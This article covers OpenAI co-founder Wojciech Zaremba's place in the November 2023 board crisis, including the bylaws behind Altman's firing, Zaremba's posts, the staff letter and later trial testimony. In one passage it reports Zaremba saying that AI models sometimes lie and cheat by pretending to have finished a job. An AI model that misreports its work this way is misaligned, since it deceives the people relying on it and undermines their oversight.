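# Wojciech Zaremba and OpenAI's November 2023 board crisis

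## How the board could fire Altman, and Zaremba's place in the company

OpenAI is the American artificial intelligence company behind ChatGPT. On 17 November 2023, the directors of OpenAI, Inc., the charity that controlled the business, dismissed its chief executive, Sam Altman. He returned five days later, after staff threatened to leave for Microsoft, and most of the directors who had voted against him lost their seats. Both directors and staff appealed to OpenAI's mission, which is to build safe artificial general intelligence (AGI) and make it benefit humanity. AGI means an AI system able to do most of the intellectual work that people do.

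Wojciech Zaremba co-founded OpenAI and still worked there in November 2023, but he had no seat on the board. He posted about the firing and signed the employee letter, but little else about his part in the crisis is public. The company's legal structure determined what he could do about the firing.

### A company underneath a charity

OpenAI began in December 2015 as a nonprofit funded by donations. By 2019 its leaders had concluded that they would need billions of dollars for computing power and staff, so they created a company under the nonprofit to raise the money. Greg Brockman and Ilya Sutskever, two co-founders who later took opposite sides in Altman's firing, explained the design in a post (OpenAI, 2019). They called the new entity, OpenAI LP, a "capped-profit" company. Investors and employees could earn a return only up to a multiple agreed in advance. The cap for first-round investors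 was 100 times their investment, so someone who invested $1 million could receive at most $100 million. Anything above the cap belonged to the nonprofit.

The nonprofit's board controlled the company. Everyone who invested or took equity agreed in writing that the company's duty to the OpenAI Charter, its statement of principles, came before their financial stake. Only a minority of directors could hold such a stake at a time, and those who did could not vote on decisions where investors' interests and the mission might conflict.

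OpenAI later added more layers to its structure. OpenAI, Inc. owned OpenAI GP LLC, which controlled the for-profit business. A holding company pooled the interests of the nonprofit, employees and investors. It owned most of OpenAI Global, LLC, the capped-profit company, and Microsoft had a minority interest. TechRepublic's *How OpenAI’s Corporate Structure Works and Why Changing It Matters* describes this structure as still in place in September 2025. OpenAI replaced it in October 2025. According to OpenAI's *Our structure*, the nonprofit is now the OpenAI Foundation, which controls a public benefit corporation and held 26% of its equity when the change took effect.

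In 2023 no outside investor had a vote on the chief executive. The venture firms Khosla Ventures, Tiger Global, a16z and Sequoia had bought in through tender offers, in which investors buy shares from employees. *How OpenAI’s unusual governance structure backfired* (Mathews, 2023) reported that these firms had no board seats, and the investor documents that Fortune reviewed appeared to contain nothing like a "key man" clause to protect them if Altman left. Microsoft had invested billions, and a backer of that size would normally expect a board seat, but the BBC's *How OpenAI created the perfect conditions for chaos* points out that the board did not have to offer one because it had a mission to serve.

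Many employees also had equity that could become very valuable, but it gave them no say over who ran the company. OpenAI's *Amended and Restated Limited Liability Company Agreement of Aestas, LLC* (2023), which governs one of the companies in the group, opens with a boxed warning that the company may never make a profit and has no obligation to make one. Under its standard terms, a quarter of a member's interest vested after a year and the rest vested monthly over the next three years.

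The courts offered investors and staff little help either. Directors of a nonprofit owe their duties to the charity's purposes, and usually only fellow directors and the state attorney general can sue to enforce them, according to *Amoral Drift in AI Corporate Governance*, a chapter in the Harvard Law Review. More broadly, the chapter argues that OpenAI guarded against the wrong people by taking power away from shareholders while leaving plenty with "superstakeholders", staff and suppliers with a large share in future profits. Microsoft is the obvious example. OpenAI trained and ran its models in Microsoft's data centres, and Fortune (2023) judged that the threat to withhold them gave Microsoft more leverage than any other investor had. But nobody could use such leverage to stop the vote without knowing about it beforehand.

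### Four votes out of six

The bylaws of OpenAI, Inc., which took effect on 4 January 2016, set the rules for removing a director. The charity filed them with California in its *Initial Registration Form* (2017). OpenAI's members were the directors themselves, rather than a wider group as in some nonprofits, and each director ceased to be a member on leaving the board. Only the members could elect or remove directors, and they could remove one at any time, "with or without cause".

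The members could also act without a meeting, prior notice or a formal vote if they signed a written consent with as many signatures as the votes needed to carry the decision at a meeting with everyone present. For a simple majority on a board of six, that means four signatures.

Firing the chief executive was a separate act, with stricter rules under the bylaws. The board could remove any officer of the corporation at will, including the chief executive, but only at a meeting or by written consent. A special meeting required at least 48 hours' notice to every director by telephone or electronic message, and written consent had to be unanimous. A majority that wanted to keep its plans from the chief executive could get around both requirements if four directors, acting as members, first removed Altman and Brockman from the board in writing. The four would then be the whole board, so their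 consent to firing Altman would be unanimous. This sequence is inferred from the bylaws. OpenAI's announcement did not describe the procedure, but the inference fits Brockman's recollection that every director except him was on the call with Altman.

The 2016 bylaws allow at most seven directors, but OpenAI listed eight in March 2019, so the members had presumably amended at least that clause by then. Other clauses may have changed too. The Economist's *OpenAI’s weird governance structure meant investors had no say over Sam Altman* still relied on the January 2016 version to explain the firing, and described a board that could add or remove directors if a majority agreed. The removal power probably survived, though its exact wording in November 2023 is less certain.

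On the morning of the firing the six directors were:

- Sam Altman, chief executive
- Greg Brockman, OpenAI's president and the board's chairman
- Ilya Sutskever, chief scientist
- Adam D'Angelo, chief executive of the question-and-answer site Quora
- Tasha McCauley, a technology entrepreneur
- Helen Toner, of Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology

Assuming that Altman and Brockman would have voted to keep their seats, the other four directors all had to agree, so the three outsiders could not fire Altman without Sutskever's vote. Sutskever also seems to have helped start the process. Toner testified in 2026, Newsday reported, that a starting point was his decision to confide some concerns about Altman. Reid Hoffman, Shivon Zilis and Will Hurd had all left the board by then. If they had stayed, four votes out of nine would not have been a majority.

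### From Friday noon to Sunday night

Most of what is known about the timing comes from a post Brockman wrote on Friday night. Axios' *How Sam Altman's ouster went down, according to OpenAI's ex-president* printed it in full. The post is one side's account, but it is specific enough to check, with times given to the minute.

On the evening of Thursday 16 November, Sutskever texted Altman to ask to talk at noon the next day. Mira Murati, the chief technology officer, learned of the plan that night. At noon on Friday, Altman joined a video call with every director but Brockman, and Sutskever told him that he was fired and the news would be out very soon. Brockman got a text at 12:19 and, at 12:23, a link to a call. Sutskever told him that he was off the board but "vital to the company", and that he would keep his job. OpenAI published its announcement at around the same time. A person familiar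 with the matter told Axios that Microsoft had about one minute's warning.

The announcement, OpenAI (2023), named Murati interim chief executive and promised a formal search for a permanent one. It explained the firing in two sentences. A "deliberative review process" had led the board to conclude that Altman "was not consistently candid in his communications with the board", which hindered it in carrying out its responsibilities, and the board had lost confidence in him. The announcement gave no example of what he had concealed or from whom, and OpenAI declined to answer questions on the point, according to *OpenAI’s ex-chairman accuses board of going rogue in firing Altman* (O'Brien, 2023). The announcement also described Brockman's removal rather gently, saying he would be "stepping down as chairman". Readers had to infer from the list of remaining directors that he had lost his seat.

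Sutskever had to defend the decision to the staff that same afternoon. Victor, Palazzolo and colleagues at the technology news site The Information reported from a transcript of the meeting that at least two employees asked him whether the firing amounted to a "coup" or a "hostile takeover". Gruber (2023) quotes a New York Times report in which a person briefed on the remarks said that Sutskever dismissed the idea of a hostile takeover and called the firing necessary to protect the mission. The blogger thezvi, in *OpenAI*, a chronology of the weekend, gives a milder reply in what appear to be Sutskever's actual words. He said he could understand why someone would choose the word "coup", but disagreed: "This was the board doing its duty to the mission of the nonprofit". When an employee asked whether backroom removals were a good way to govern such an important company, he conceded that there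 was "a not ideal element to it".

That defence of the board's motive and its right to act did not explain what Altman had done. The staff already knew that the board had the power to fire him.

Brockman quit within hours. His message to staff ended by saying that he still believed in the mission of creating safe AGI for the benefit of humanity, as Giles (2023) reported that evening in *The exodus from OpenAI grows after CEO Sam Altman is pushed out*. By Friday night, the man who announced the firing had cited the same purpose. Three senior researchers also resigned that night. Victor and Efrati, in *Three Senior OpenAI Researchers Resign as Crisis Deepens*, identified them as Jakub Pachocki, the director of research, Aleksander Madry, who headed a team that evaluated potential risks from AI, and Szymon Sidor, who had been at OpenAI for seven years. Madry's departure is hard to reconcile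 with a simple split between safety people and product people.

Over the weekend Altman's supporters tried to reverse the decision. Tiger Global and Sequoia worked behind the scenes, and Microsoft joined the effort. The directors faced two deadlines to resign, at 5 p.m. Pacific time on Saturday and again on Sunday, and let both pass. According to press reports that thezvi collected, the board agreed in principle to resign, but the talks stalled over who would replace the directors and whether they would issue a statement clearing Altman of wrongdoing. Such a statement would have been legally risky after what they had published on Friday. On Sunday Altman went to OpenAI's offices at the invitation of Murati and other executives and posted a photograph of himself with a visitor's badge. Bloomberg reported that the board's interim chief executive was by then trying to rehire him, while the board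 looked for someone else to take the job.

The board appointed Emmett Shear, a co-founder of the video-streaming site Twitch, late on Sunday 19 November. The talks were over, and OpenAI had its third chief executive in three days. Shear wrote in his first note that he had checked the reasoning before he accepted, and that the board had not removed Altman over "any specific disagreement on safety". This is compatible with Sutskever's appeal to the mission, despite some tension between the two. Directors who cannot rely on what the chief executive tells them may well decide that they can no longer protect the mission, even if they don't disagree with any particular safety decision.

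### Zaremba's position

Zaremba is a Polish computer scientist and one of OpenAI's co-founders. He first ran its robotics work, whose best-known result was a robotic hand that could solve a Rubik's Cube. After OpenAI dissolved the robotics team in 2020, he managed teams working on the GPT models, the language models underlying ChatGPT. His teams also worked on Codex, OpenAI's code-writing model, and GitHub Copilot, a programming assistant from Microsoft-owned GitHub. By November 2023, he had spent about three years on technology central to OpenAI's business and its partnership with Microsoft.

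Zaremba can safely be called a co-founder in November 2023, but the main documents of the crisis do not give him a more specific title. The board's announcement and Brockman's post do not mention him. The published copy of the employee letter lists him fourth, behind Murati and two other executives, which suggests seniority, but it includes no job titles.

Zaremba clearly had no vote on the firing. The co-founders on the board in November 2023 were Altman, Brockman and Sutskever, and neither the 2017 filing nor OpenAI's 2019 list names Zaremba as a director. The charity's only members were its directors, so he could not vote as a member, and any equity he held would not have given him a vote. Brockman believed that the management team, apart from Murati, learned of the firing only after it had happened. If that is right, Zaremba had no chance to argue against it beforehand.

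Zaremba had written research papers with Sutskever since 2013, before OpenAI existed, and had worked with Altman and Brockman since the company's early days. He was not among the researchers who resigned on Friday night, and on Monday he signed the letter as an employee.

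## What Zaremba posted about the firing

Zaremba's first known public reaction to the firing was a short post on X (formerly Twitter). He wrote that he was sad to see Altman and Brockman go, that he loved and respected them, and that "the mission of the OpenAI is bigger than any of us". No other comment on the firing in his own name is known from those five days.

The text circulates as a copy in a collection of reactions, and the exact time Zaremba posted it is uncertain. He must have posted it after Brockman quit, since he wrote as if both Altman and Brockman had already left. Giles's story on Brockman's resignation is timestamped 8:22 p.m. Eastern on Friday, or 5:22 p.m. in San Francisco, so Zaremba probably posted that evening, within hours of the firing. That limits how much one can read into the post, because the talks about bringing Altman back and replacing the directors came over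 the weekend.

### What he wrote and what he left out

Brockman also posted that night, and he blamed the board. "Sam and I are shocked and saddened by what the board did", he wrote, in a line that O'Brien's report used in its headline. Zaremba was upset that the two men were leaving, but wrote nothing about who had made them leave. Anyone who had missed the day's news could have taken his post for a farewell to two colleagues who had found other jobs. In fact, the board had fired Altman, and Brockman had resigned after the other directors removed him from the board.

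The words about love and respect are the closest Zaremba came to taking a side. A few hours earlier, the board had announced that Altman was "not consistently candid" with it. Zaremba almost certainly knew this and still said publicly that he respected Altman. That is far from denying the charge. People can love and respect a colleague who has misled a board, and Zaremba was not on the board, so he was in no position to judge what Altman had told it. But if the announcement had convinced him that Altman was untrustworthy, he probably would not have mentioned respect. He neither praised nor blamed Sutskever, his old co-author.

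The sentence about the mission is harder to interpret, because both sides invoked the mission that day. Sutskever had defended the firing to the staff as the board's duty to the mission, and Brockman had said when he resigned that he still believed in it. If a director had written "bigger than any of us", it would have justified the firing by implying that no chief executive is worth keeping at the mission's expense. But Zaremba was an employee who had just seen two friends leave, so the phrase sounds more like consolation, and perhaps a way of telling colleagues that the work would go on.

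Evan Morikawa, an engineering manager at OpenAI, posted something similar the same night, writing that the team was staying for the bigger mission. Zaremba never said that he was staying, though his post suggests it. If many employees felt this way on Friday night, the directors had some reason to hope that the company would settle down under Murati. But two posts are weak evidence that many did, and three senior researchers resigned the same evening.

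Zaremba neither accused nor defended the board. He did not ask for anyone's reinstatement or threaten to leave, although on Monday he signed a letter that did both. He may have accepted the firing on Friday and changed his mind over the weekend, but what he posted doesn't establish that. The board had given no example of what Altman had concealed, so employees had very little basis for judging the decision. Zaremba also had old ties to people on both sides. Either would be reason enough to say something kind about the people leaving and wait.

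### "OpenAI is nothing without its people"

Early on Monday 20 November, Murati and several other employees posted the same sentence on X, "OpenAI is nothing without its people", according to Engadget's *Most of OpenAI's staff threatens to quit unless the board resigns* (2023). Anyone following along, including the directors and Microsoft, could watch the number of dissenters grow as more staff repeated it. Murati's post was especially awkward for the board, which had made her interim chief executive on Friday and replaced her on Sunday night.

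Taken literally, the slogan conflicts with what Zaremba had written, since he put the mission above every individual at OpenAI and his colleagues were now saying that the company was worth nothing without those individuals. One person could still believe both, because a company that loses nearly all of its employees can't pursue its mission. The situation had also changed since Friday, when the question was whether OpenAI could manage without Altman and Brockman. By Monday, it was whether the company could manage without most of its staff.

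No known post by Zaremba repeats the slogan, replies to Altman's messages that weekend, or marks Altman's return on 22 November. He may have written some or all of these, since old posts on X are hard to search and easy to delete. If he did not take part in the campaign, that would be weak evidence about his loyalties, because he signed the letter the same day.

One other post by Zaremba, about ChatGPT's voice feature, seems to date from that week. OpenAI opened the feature to free users on Tuesday 21 November, while the company was still in turmoil. Gizmodo's *Former OpenAI Exec Announces ChatGPT Voice Is Now Available to All* reports that Brockman, who had quit four days earlier, announced the launch on X and urged people to try it. Since even Brockman promoted the feature that week, Zaremba's post about it is not evidence that he sided with the board or was indifferent to the crisis.

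### What he has said since

Zaremba does not appear to have given a public account of the crisis since. The nearest thing to a comment is a 267-word farewell note he posted on X on 27 September 2024, after Murati, chief research officer Bob McGrew and Barret Zoph, a vice-president for research, announced that week that they were leaving OpenAI.

In his note, Zaremba wrote that the departures had made him think of parents in the Middle Ages who lost six of their eight children and had to find joy in the two who lived. Nick Wingfield, who quoted parts of the note in a newsletter for The Information, was puzzled by the comparison and pointed out that the three executives were not dead. Zaremba also shared a memory of McGrew reprimanding him for getting into a Jacuzzi with a co-worker.

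In the same note he wrote that Altman, "despite all his shortcomings and mistakes, has created an incredible organization". Zaremba was writing about three other departures, after a year in which many people had left. The passages that Wingfield quoted do not mention the firing or specify any shortcoming or mistake, so they do not link the remark to the board's complaint of ten months before. The remark does show that he was willing to criticise Altman in public, at least in general terms, while working for him.

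The note is more useful for showing how Zaremba writes when colleagues leave. In 2023 he expressed affection for Altman and Brockman, then turned to the mission, which would outlast them. In 2024 he did much the same, but turned to the surviving children instead of the mission. So the restraint of his Friday-night post may reflect his temperament as much as any view of the board. It is hard to believe a press office approved the Jacuzzi story, which makes it a little more likely that he wrote the earlier post himself too.

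By then, only Zaremba and Altman of the original 11 founders were still working full-time at OpenAI, according to Fortune (2024). A former employee told the magazine that OpenAI was "a different company" without Sutskever and "a very different company" without Brockman. Zaremba had written nearly the opposite on the night Brockman quit.

He spoke at much greater length in Polish on 1 August 2025, in a sports hall in his home town of Kluczbork, in south-west Poland. The event opened with a film in which relatives and teachers recalled his childhood. *Wojciech Zaremba – Twórca ChatGPT w Kluczborku* (2025), a transcript in rough English translation, covers the conversation that followed. Neither he nor anyone else raised the firing in the first 55 minutes. The setting did little to encourage it. His main interviewer, Maciej Kawecki, assured him at one point that he would not ask about OpenAI's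 plans, since those were inner secrets.

Zaremba told the audience that people had good reason to worry about systems more intelligent than humans, and that part of his work was finding ways to detect and eliminate lying by AI models. More often, he said, the models cheated out of something like laziness, by pretending to have finished a job. He also said that OpenAI starts from what the technology could achieve and then asks how to limit the harm, and that people who concentrate mainly on the harm end up paralysed. These remarks are a fair guide to what he means by the company's mission, though he made them nearly two years after the crisis and was talking about AI in general.

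### His job at the OpenAI Foundation

A 2026 copy of Zaremba's X profile lists his field as AI resilience at the OpenAI Foundation, the same charity whose directors fired Altman in 2023. On 24 March 2026, the foundation's chair confirmed in *Update on the OpenAI Foundation* that Zaremba was joining as Head of AI Resilience (Taylor, 2026).

Zaremba gave up frontier research to take the job, Heath (2026) reported in *OpenAI's quiet co-founder steps out* after interviewing him. Heath called him one of OpenAI's least well-known co-founders. He also reported that, after working on robotics there, Zaremba started the team that shapes the personality of OpenAI's models and another effort that led to its reasoning models, which work through a problem in steps before they answer.

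The foundation uses "resilience" to mean preparing society for the problems that more capable AI will bring. Taylor listed three initial concerns: the effects of AI on children and young people, biological threats, and the safety of the models themselves, for which the foundation would support independent testing and stronger industry standards. Heath reported that Zaremba's programme had added cybersecurity by June. According to Taylor, the foundation's $25 billion commitment covers curing diseases as well as resilience, although Heath's headline material describes it as a bet on resilience. The foundation expected to spend at least $1 billion across all its programmes over the following year.

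Zaremba's essay *Resilience in the age of AI*, published on 1 June 2026, still begins by restating OpenAI's mission. But he was less confident that OpenAI could fulfil it by building good models. He told Heath that even the safest models would not solve the problem of disappearing jobs. He compared AI to fire and electricity, which nobody can align either, and concluded that people would have to be resilient to the outcomes. In Kluczbork he had explained alignment as getting an AI system to behave the way its creators wanted. He has presumably not given up on that, since his programme funds model safety among other things.

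## The employee letter and how its threat worked

By Monday 20 November, Zaremba had joined the revolt against the board. His name is fourth on the employee letter signed that day, after Mira Murati, chief operating officer Brad Lightcap and chief strategy officer Jason Kwon. The first 24 names are not in alphabetical order and include most of the company's senior people, while the rest are roughly alphabetical by first name. His place on the list therefore probably reflects his standing in the company, and it doesn't show when he signed or how strongly he felt.

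Altman also counted Zaremba among the company's leaders. In a message OpenAI published after the crisis, Altman thanked a "leadership team" of 17 people by first name, including "Wojciech". The staff wrote in their letter that the leadership team had negotiated with the board around the clock. Zaremba may have taken part, but no known account of those talks mentions him.

### What the staff demanded

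The staff began by writing that they had built the best models, that their work on safety and governance shaped global norms, and that millions of people used their products. They said the way the directors had fired Altman and removed Brockman from the board had put all of this at risk and "undermined our mission and company".

This complaint was about process. The signatories wrote that the directors had never provided written evidence for their allegations, despite many requests. They did not say that Altman had been honest with the board, which most of them had no way of knowing.

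The staff then argued that the directors were unfit to oversee OpenAI. They wrote that the directors had negotiated in bad faith, replaced Murati as interim chief executive within two days of appointing her, and told executives that OpenAI's destruction "would be consistent with the mission". Fair or not, these charges explain why the staff asked for more than Altman's return. If the directors were incompetent, bringing him back under the same board would have solved little.

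The staff therefore wanted every director to resign, and the board to appoint two new lead independent directors, "such as Bret Taylor and Will Hurd", and reinstate Altman and Brockman. Hurd, a politician, had sat on the board before. Taylor was a technology executive with close ties to Altman, according to Wired's *OpenAI Staff Threaten to Quit Unless Board Resigns*, so his independence was debatable. Over the weekend, Fortune (2023) had reported that Taylor was slated for a new board, along with someone from Microsoft, and that Murati and other executives wanted the old board out. The executives had failed to get these terms, and hundreds of employees had now signed a letter demanding them.

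The threat was more hedged than most headlines suggested. The signatories wrote that they "may choose to resign" and join Altman and Brockman at Microsoft. Two sentences later, they wrote more firmly that they "will take this step imminently" unless the board met their demands. They set no date, and nobody had to hand in notice to sign. Reuters' *OpenAI staff threaten to quit unless board resigns* (2023) cited a person who said that about 500 employees "would resign", which made a conditional threat sound more like a decision.

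### Why the threat was hard to ignore

The staff had no vote on the board. Sutskever did, but he changed sides too late to block the firing. Shortly before the letter came out, he posted that he deeply regretted his part in the board's actions, and he signed the letter, twelfth on the list. The board could not have fired Altman on Friday without him, but by Monday it had only four members, and the other three, D'Angelo, McCauley and Toner, could outvote him. Under the 2016 bylaws, reversing the decision would have required Sutskever and two of those three.

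The staff also needed the directors' cooperation to remove them. Only the sitting directors could elect new ones, so the signatories had to ask people they had just called incompetent to choose their own successors before leaving.

The employees could leave the board in charge of an empty company. Hundreds of people can rarely make that threat together, because few of them have another job waiting. But on Sunday Microsoft committed to hiring Altman, Brockman and any OpenAI staff who wanted to follow them, according to The Irish Times' *OpenAI board stands firm in face of staff revolt* (2023), which carried a Financial Times report. The signatories wrote that Microsoft had assured them of positions for everyone. Other companies were also trying to hire OpenAI's staff. Marc Benioff, the chief executive of the software company Salesforce, asked OpenAI's researchers for their CVs and offered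 to match their salaries.

The threat could work even if nobody accepted Microsoft's offer. As Engadget noted, even Altman's and Brockman's move to Microsoft was not final on Monday, since they might still return to OpenAI if the directors stepped aside. According to later press accounts, many employees did not want to work for Microsoft. But the directors could not be sure how many would go, and they would have had to risk the company to find out. Microsoft's chief executive, Satya Nadella, said he would back Altman wherever he ended up.

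Investors, including the venture firm Thrive Capital, were also working to bring Altman back. Before the firing, Thrive had been preparing to lead a new tender offer for employees' shares, and that sale was now in doubt. Platformer's *OpenAI's alignment problem* put the company's value to investors at as much as $90 billion. Without its staff, the company would be worth a small fraction of that. Other investors were exploring legal action. One person at a venture fund told the Financial Times that it could come as soon as the next day, but did not say what form it would take. Meanwhile, OpenAI's customers were approaching rivals such as Anthropic and Cohere in case the company collapsed.

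The board did not give way on Monday. A person with direct knowledge of the talks told the Financial Times that the directors were ready to test whether employees would really quit. The charity's mission was to serve humanity, so a director might conclude that no OpenAI was better than one the board could not supervise. Threatening to destroy the company was unlikely to persuade a director who believed that.

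The weakness in that position was that staff who left would keep building powerful AI at Microsoft, under Altman, where the nonprofit board would have no say over them. Nadella was already promising that the new unit would set "a new pace for innovation". So even a director who cared only about the mission, and not about OpenAI's survival, had a reason to settle.

### From 505 signatures to 747

CBS News' *Hundreds of OpenAI workers threaten to quit unless Sam Altman is reinstated* reported that the technology journalist Kara Swisher first posted the letter online. On Monday morning, she reported that 505 of 700 employees, or 72%, had signed. OpenAI had about 770 employees, so the share was 66%. Engadget reported more than 700 signatures by 2:33 p.m. Eastern time, and Wired reported 738 by 5:10 p.m. By the end of the day, the Financial Times reported 747, about 97% of the staff.

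Reports disagree on the number of signatures mostly because employees kept signing while reporters were writing. The published copies also lagged behind the total. Silicon Republic found 599 names on one copy when about 700 people had already signed. The copy with Zaremba in fourth place has 667 names, followed by an empty line numbered 668, and a later copy had 702. The figure of 747 came from people with direct knowledge rather than from a published list, so outsiders could not check the last few dozen names. Those names make little difference, since 87% of the company had already signed when the count was 667.

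A few readers checked the early lists for people who worked on alignment and found several missing. They compared the signatures with the ten people credited on a 2023 OpenAI project in which one language model wrote explanations of the neurons in another. One of the ten had left the company by then. Of the other nine, only Sutskever, Gabriel Goh and Henk Tillman are on the 667-name copy. Two more had signed by the 702-name version, bringing the total to five of nine, compared with about nine in ten employees overall.

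The missing signatures don't establish that the safety researchers sided with the board, because nine people from a single project are a very small sample and some may have been asleep, travelling or slow to sign. Jan Leike, one of the four still missing, posted that he too thought the board should resign, and Altman's message of thanks includes a "Jan" in the leadership team. Other people who worked on safety did sign, including Chelsea Voss (number 144), whom OpenAI had hired in 2019 as an alignment engineer.

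### Why people signed

Voss (2023) explained the next day that Altman and Brockman had earned Voss's trust "over and over and over again" in four years at the company, and had Voss's respect as leaders. This is first-hand evidence of loyalty, but it comes from one employee, writing in public while the outcome was still undecided. Carter (2023) noted that some signatories took a greater risk, because they were in the United States on work visas and could have lost the right to stay if they resigned. Carter took this as a measure of the loyalty Altman inspired. It may also show how safe the Microsoft offer seemed, since a company that wanted the entire staff would presumably have sponsored their visas.

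Money is the most obvious of the other motives. Employees who hoped to sell shares in the tender offer needed OpenAI to survive, preferably under the chief executive investors wanted. That gave them a reason to want Altman back at OpenAI, but little reason to leave for Microsoft. An employee who signed mainly to protect their shares was betting that the board would give in before anyone had to leave.

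Others may have feared for the company, their teams and their work. The longer the dispute lasted, the more customers and employees OpenAI might lose, and Altman's return looked like the quickest way to end it. In a podcast interview in May 2024, Toner said that staff had been led to see only two possibilities, Altman's immediate return or the destruction of the company, when there were others.

In the same interview she alleged that employees were afraid of Altman because he had retaliated against people who criticised him. Toner was one of the directors whom the signatories had called incompetent, so she had an interest in the idea that they signed under pressure. But Leopold Aschenbrenner, a researcher who refused to sign, has also said that there was some pressure. He agreed that the directors should go but objected to details of the letter, in particular that it did not require the whole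 new board to be independent. When several executives head a list and nearly everyone else is on it, missing names are easy to spot, which would create some pressure even if nobody threatened anyone.

The board gave employees little reason not to sign. Lightcap had told staff in a leaked memo that the firing came from a breakdown in communication, not malfeasance. Shear had ruled out a specific disagreement over safety as the cause. Platformer argued that such statements all but exonerated Altman and that the directors' silence made him the hero. Employees deciding on Monday whether to sign had heard a great deal from Altman's supporters and almost nothing specific from the board.

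One person could easily have had several of these motives, and nobody surveyed the signatories. The signatures are poor evidence of what people thought of Altman. Murati's is first on the list, yet Fortune (2024) reported that she had written Altman a private memo questioning his management and shared her concerns with the board, which relied partly on them to force him out. Sutskever also signed, three days after voting to fire him. Both may still have had doubts about Altman and decided that losing the company would be worse.

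### The settlement

Late on Monday Anna Makanju, a vice-president and the sixth name on the letter, wrote to staff that "intense discussions" were under way and would resume after some sleep. The talks ended late on Tuesday 21 November in San Francisco, already Wednesday on the east coast. OpenAI announced an agreement "in principle" for Altman to return as chief executive, in a statement reproduced in CentrumXP's *Sam Altman wraca do OpenAI jako CEO z nowym zarzadem*. The new initial board would consist of Taylor as chair, the former US Treasury secretary Larry Summers, and D'Angelo.

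The staff got most of what they had asked for. Altman and Brockman returned to the company, Taylor joined the board, and Sutskever, Toner and McCauley lost their seats. But D'Angelo, who had voted for the firing, kept his seat, although the letter had called for every director to resign. Hurd, whom the letter had also proposed, did not get a seat. Altman and Brockman had wanted their board seats back, but they gave that up.

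Both sides also agreed to an investigation, which the staff had not asked for. When Toner (2023) formally resigned a week later, she wrote that the incoming board would supervise "a full independent review". She added that the firing had been about the board's ability to supervise the company, and that the directors had not been trying to slow its work. The review and the empty seats were concessions, which suggests that the outgoing directors still had some bargaining power on Tuesday night.

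The threat of mass resignation very likely forced the compromise, since the directors had rejected similar terms on Sunday, before the letter existed. The letter's separate effect is harder to judge, because Microsoft, the investors and the customers were also applying pressure in the same two days. The deal came before the staff had to act, so nobody knows how many of the 747 would have left.

### The letter beside Zaremba's post

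On Monday Zaremba signed a letter that made the return of two people a condition for staying at OpenAI, though on Friday he had put the mission above any individual there.

Zaremba may have changed his mind. When he posted, Altman and Brockman had just left and Murati, a colleague, was in charge. On Saturday night Kwon told employees that the company was "optimistic" about getting both men back, but on Sunday the board chose Shear, an outsider. Someone who had accepted the loss on Friday could reasonably want to reverse it once that seemed possible. The timing is consistent with a change of mind, but the same is true for almost anyone who signed, and his post never showed that he had accepted the firing.

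He may instead have come to see the board as the threat to the mission, in which case he could have signed the letter without contradicting his post. If the mission is bigger than Altman, it is also bigger than individual directors such as D'Angelo and Toner. Murati and colleagues made a similar argument when they accused the directors of undermining the mission and of being willing to see the company destroyed.

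The text of the letter supports that reading, but the letter was a collective statement. Zaremba is not known to have drafted any of it, and people often sign letters because they want the result, without agreeing with every sentence. Both explanations could also be true, since the events of the weekend could have turned him against the board. Zaremba does few interviews, as Heath remarked, and he has not publicly explained why he signed.

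By signing, Zaremba took a side against Sutskever, which he had avoided doing on Friday. The letter demanded that all current directors resign, including Sutskever, his co-author of ten years. By the time the list of signatories came out, Sutskever had signed the letter too, eight lines below Zaremba.

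## The letter's charges against the board, tested by later evidence

The staff complained in their letter that the directors had never given them written evidence against Altman. Sutskever signed the letter, although he had sent D'Angelo, McCauley and Toner 52 pages of such evidence before the firing. The details came out through a lawsuit by Elon Musk, a co-founder who left OpenAI's board in 2018. Musk accused Altman and Brockman of abandoning the charity's purpose to enrich themselves. Lawyers questioned Sutskever under oath in October 2025. He, Altman, Murati, Toner and McCauley all testified at the trial in Oakland, California, in spring 2026, some of them on video.

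On 18 May 2026 the jury found that Musk had filed his claims after the statute of limitations expired, so the verdict did not resolve any questions about the firing. These witnesses testified under oath, but most of them had their reputations or large sums of money at stake. Zaremba is not known to have testified, and the published pages of Sutskever's deposition do not mention him.

### The evidence against Altman

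On the first page of his memo, Sutskever wrote that Altman "exhibits a consistent pattern of lying" and that he undermined his executives and pitted them against one another. One of the outside directors, most likely D'Angelo, had asked Sutskever for screenshots, according to the *Ilya Sutskever Deposition Transcript*. Sutskever thought the board should dismiss Altman. He sent the memo in a disappearing email because he feared a leak, and he kept it from Altman because he believed Altman would find a way to end the discussions. He also wrote a similar memo about Brockman.

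In April 2026 Ronan Farrow and Andrew Marantz of The New Yorker reported on a dossier of about 70 pages that Sutskever and others had compiled. The extra pages may be the Brockman memo, but that is a guess. Dario Amodei, who left OpenAI and co-founded its rival Anthropic, had also written memos, according to Semafor's *New Yorker investigation raises questions over Sam Altman’s trustworthiness* (2026).

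Toner had already given examples in her May 2024 podcast interview. She said Altman had withheld information for years and in some cases lied outright to the board. Fortune (2024) highlighted her claim that the directors learned from Twitter that ChatGPT had launched. She also said that Altman had not told them he owned the OpenAI Startup Fund, while presenting himself as a director with no financial interest in the company, and that he had given them inaccurate information about its safety processes. The first two examples concern information he withheld, and only the third accuses him of telling the board something false.

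Shivon Zilis, who was on the board when ChatGPT came out, supported the first example at the trial. She testified that the board "voiced extreme concern" that ChatGPT was released without any communication to the directors, according to Khaleej Times' *In OpenAI trial, former technology chief says Altman sowed 'chaos,' distrust* (2026). Her testimony calls for caution because she works for one of Musk's companies and has four children with him, but Toner had told the same story two years earlier.

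Murati testified that Altman had told her OpenAI's lawyers had cleared a new model to skip the internal board that reviewed models' safety before release, according to Harrison Dupré (2026), in *Under Threat of Perjury*. Asked under oath whether she believed he was telling the truth, she answered "no". Sutskever's memo has a section on what appears to be the same episode, but he knew about it only through her, whereas her testimony was first-hand.

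McCauley described the board's reasons as "buckets of concerns": Altman's resistance to oversight, his lies, and complaints from senior leaders. She also testified that others in the company were copying his dishonesty, according to The Mendocino Voice (2026). Toner described a pattern of behaviour with no single cause. This may partly explain why the board's announcement was so vague, since a pattern is harder to summarise than a single scandal, and any one example might have looked too small to justify the firing.

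Altman rejected all this. "I believe I am an honest and trustworthy businessperson," he told the court (Ortutay and O'Brien, 2026, *Sam Altman defends himself as a ‘honest and trustworthy businessperson’*). He also testified that the firing had felt like "an incredible betrayal" (quoted in California Insider). In these answers he gave his view of the firing but did not rebut any particular episode.

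### What WilmerHale found

The new board hired the law firm WilmerHale in December 2023 to investigate. The firm conducted dozens of interviews and reviewed more than 30,000 documents. In March 2024 OpenAI published a summary of the findings and announced that Altman would rejoin the board.

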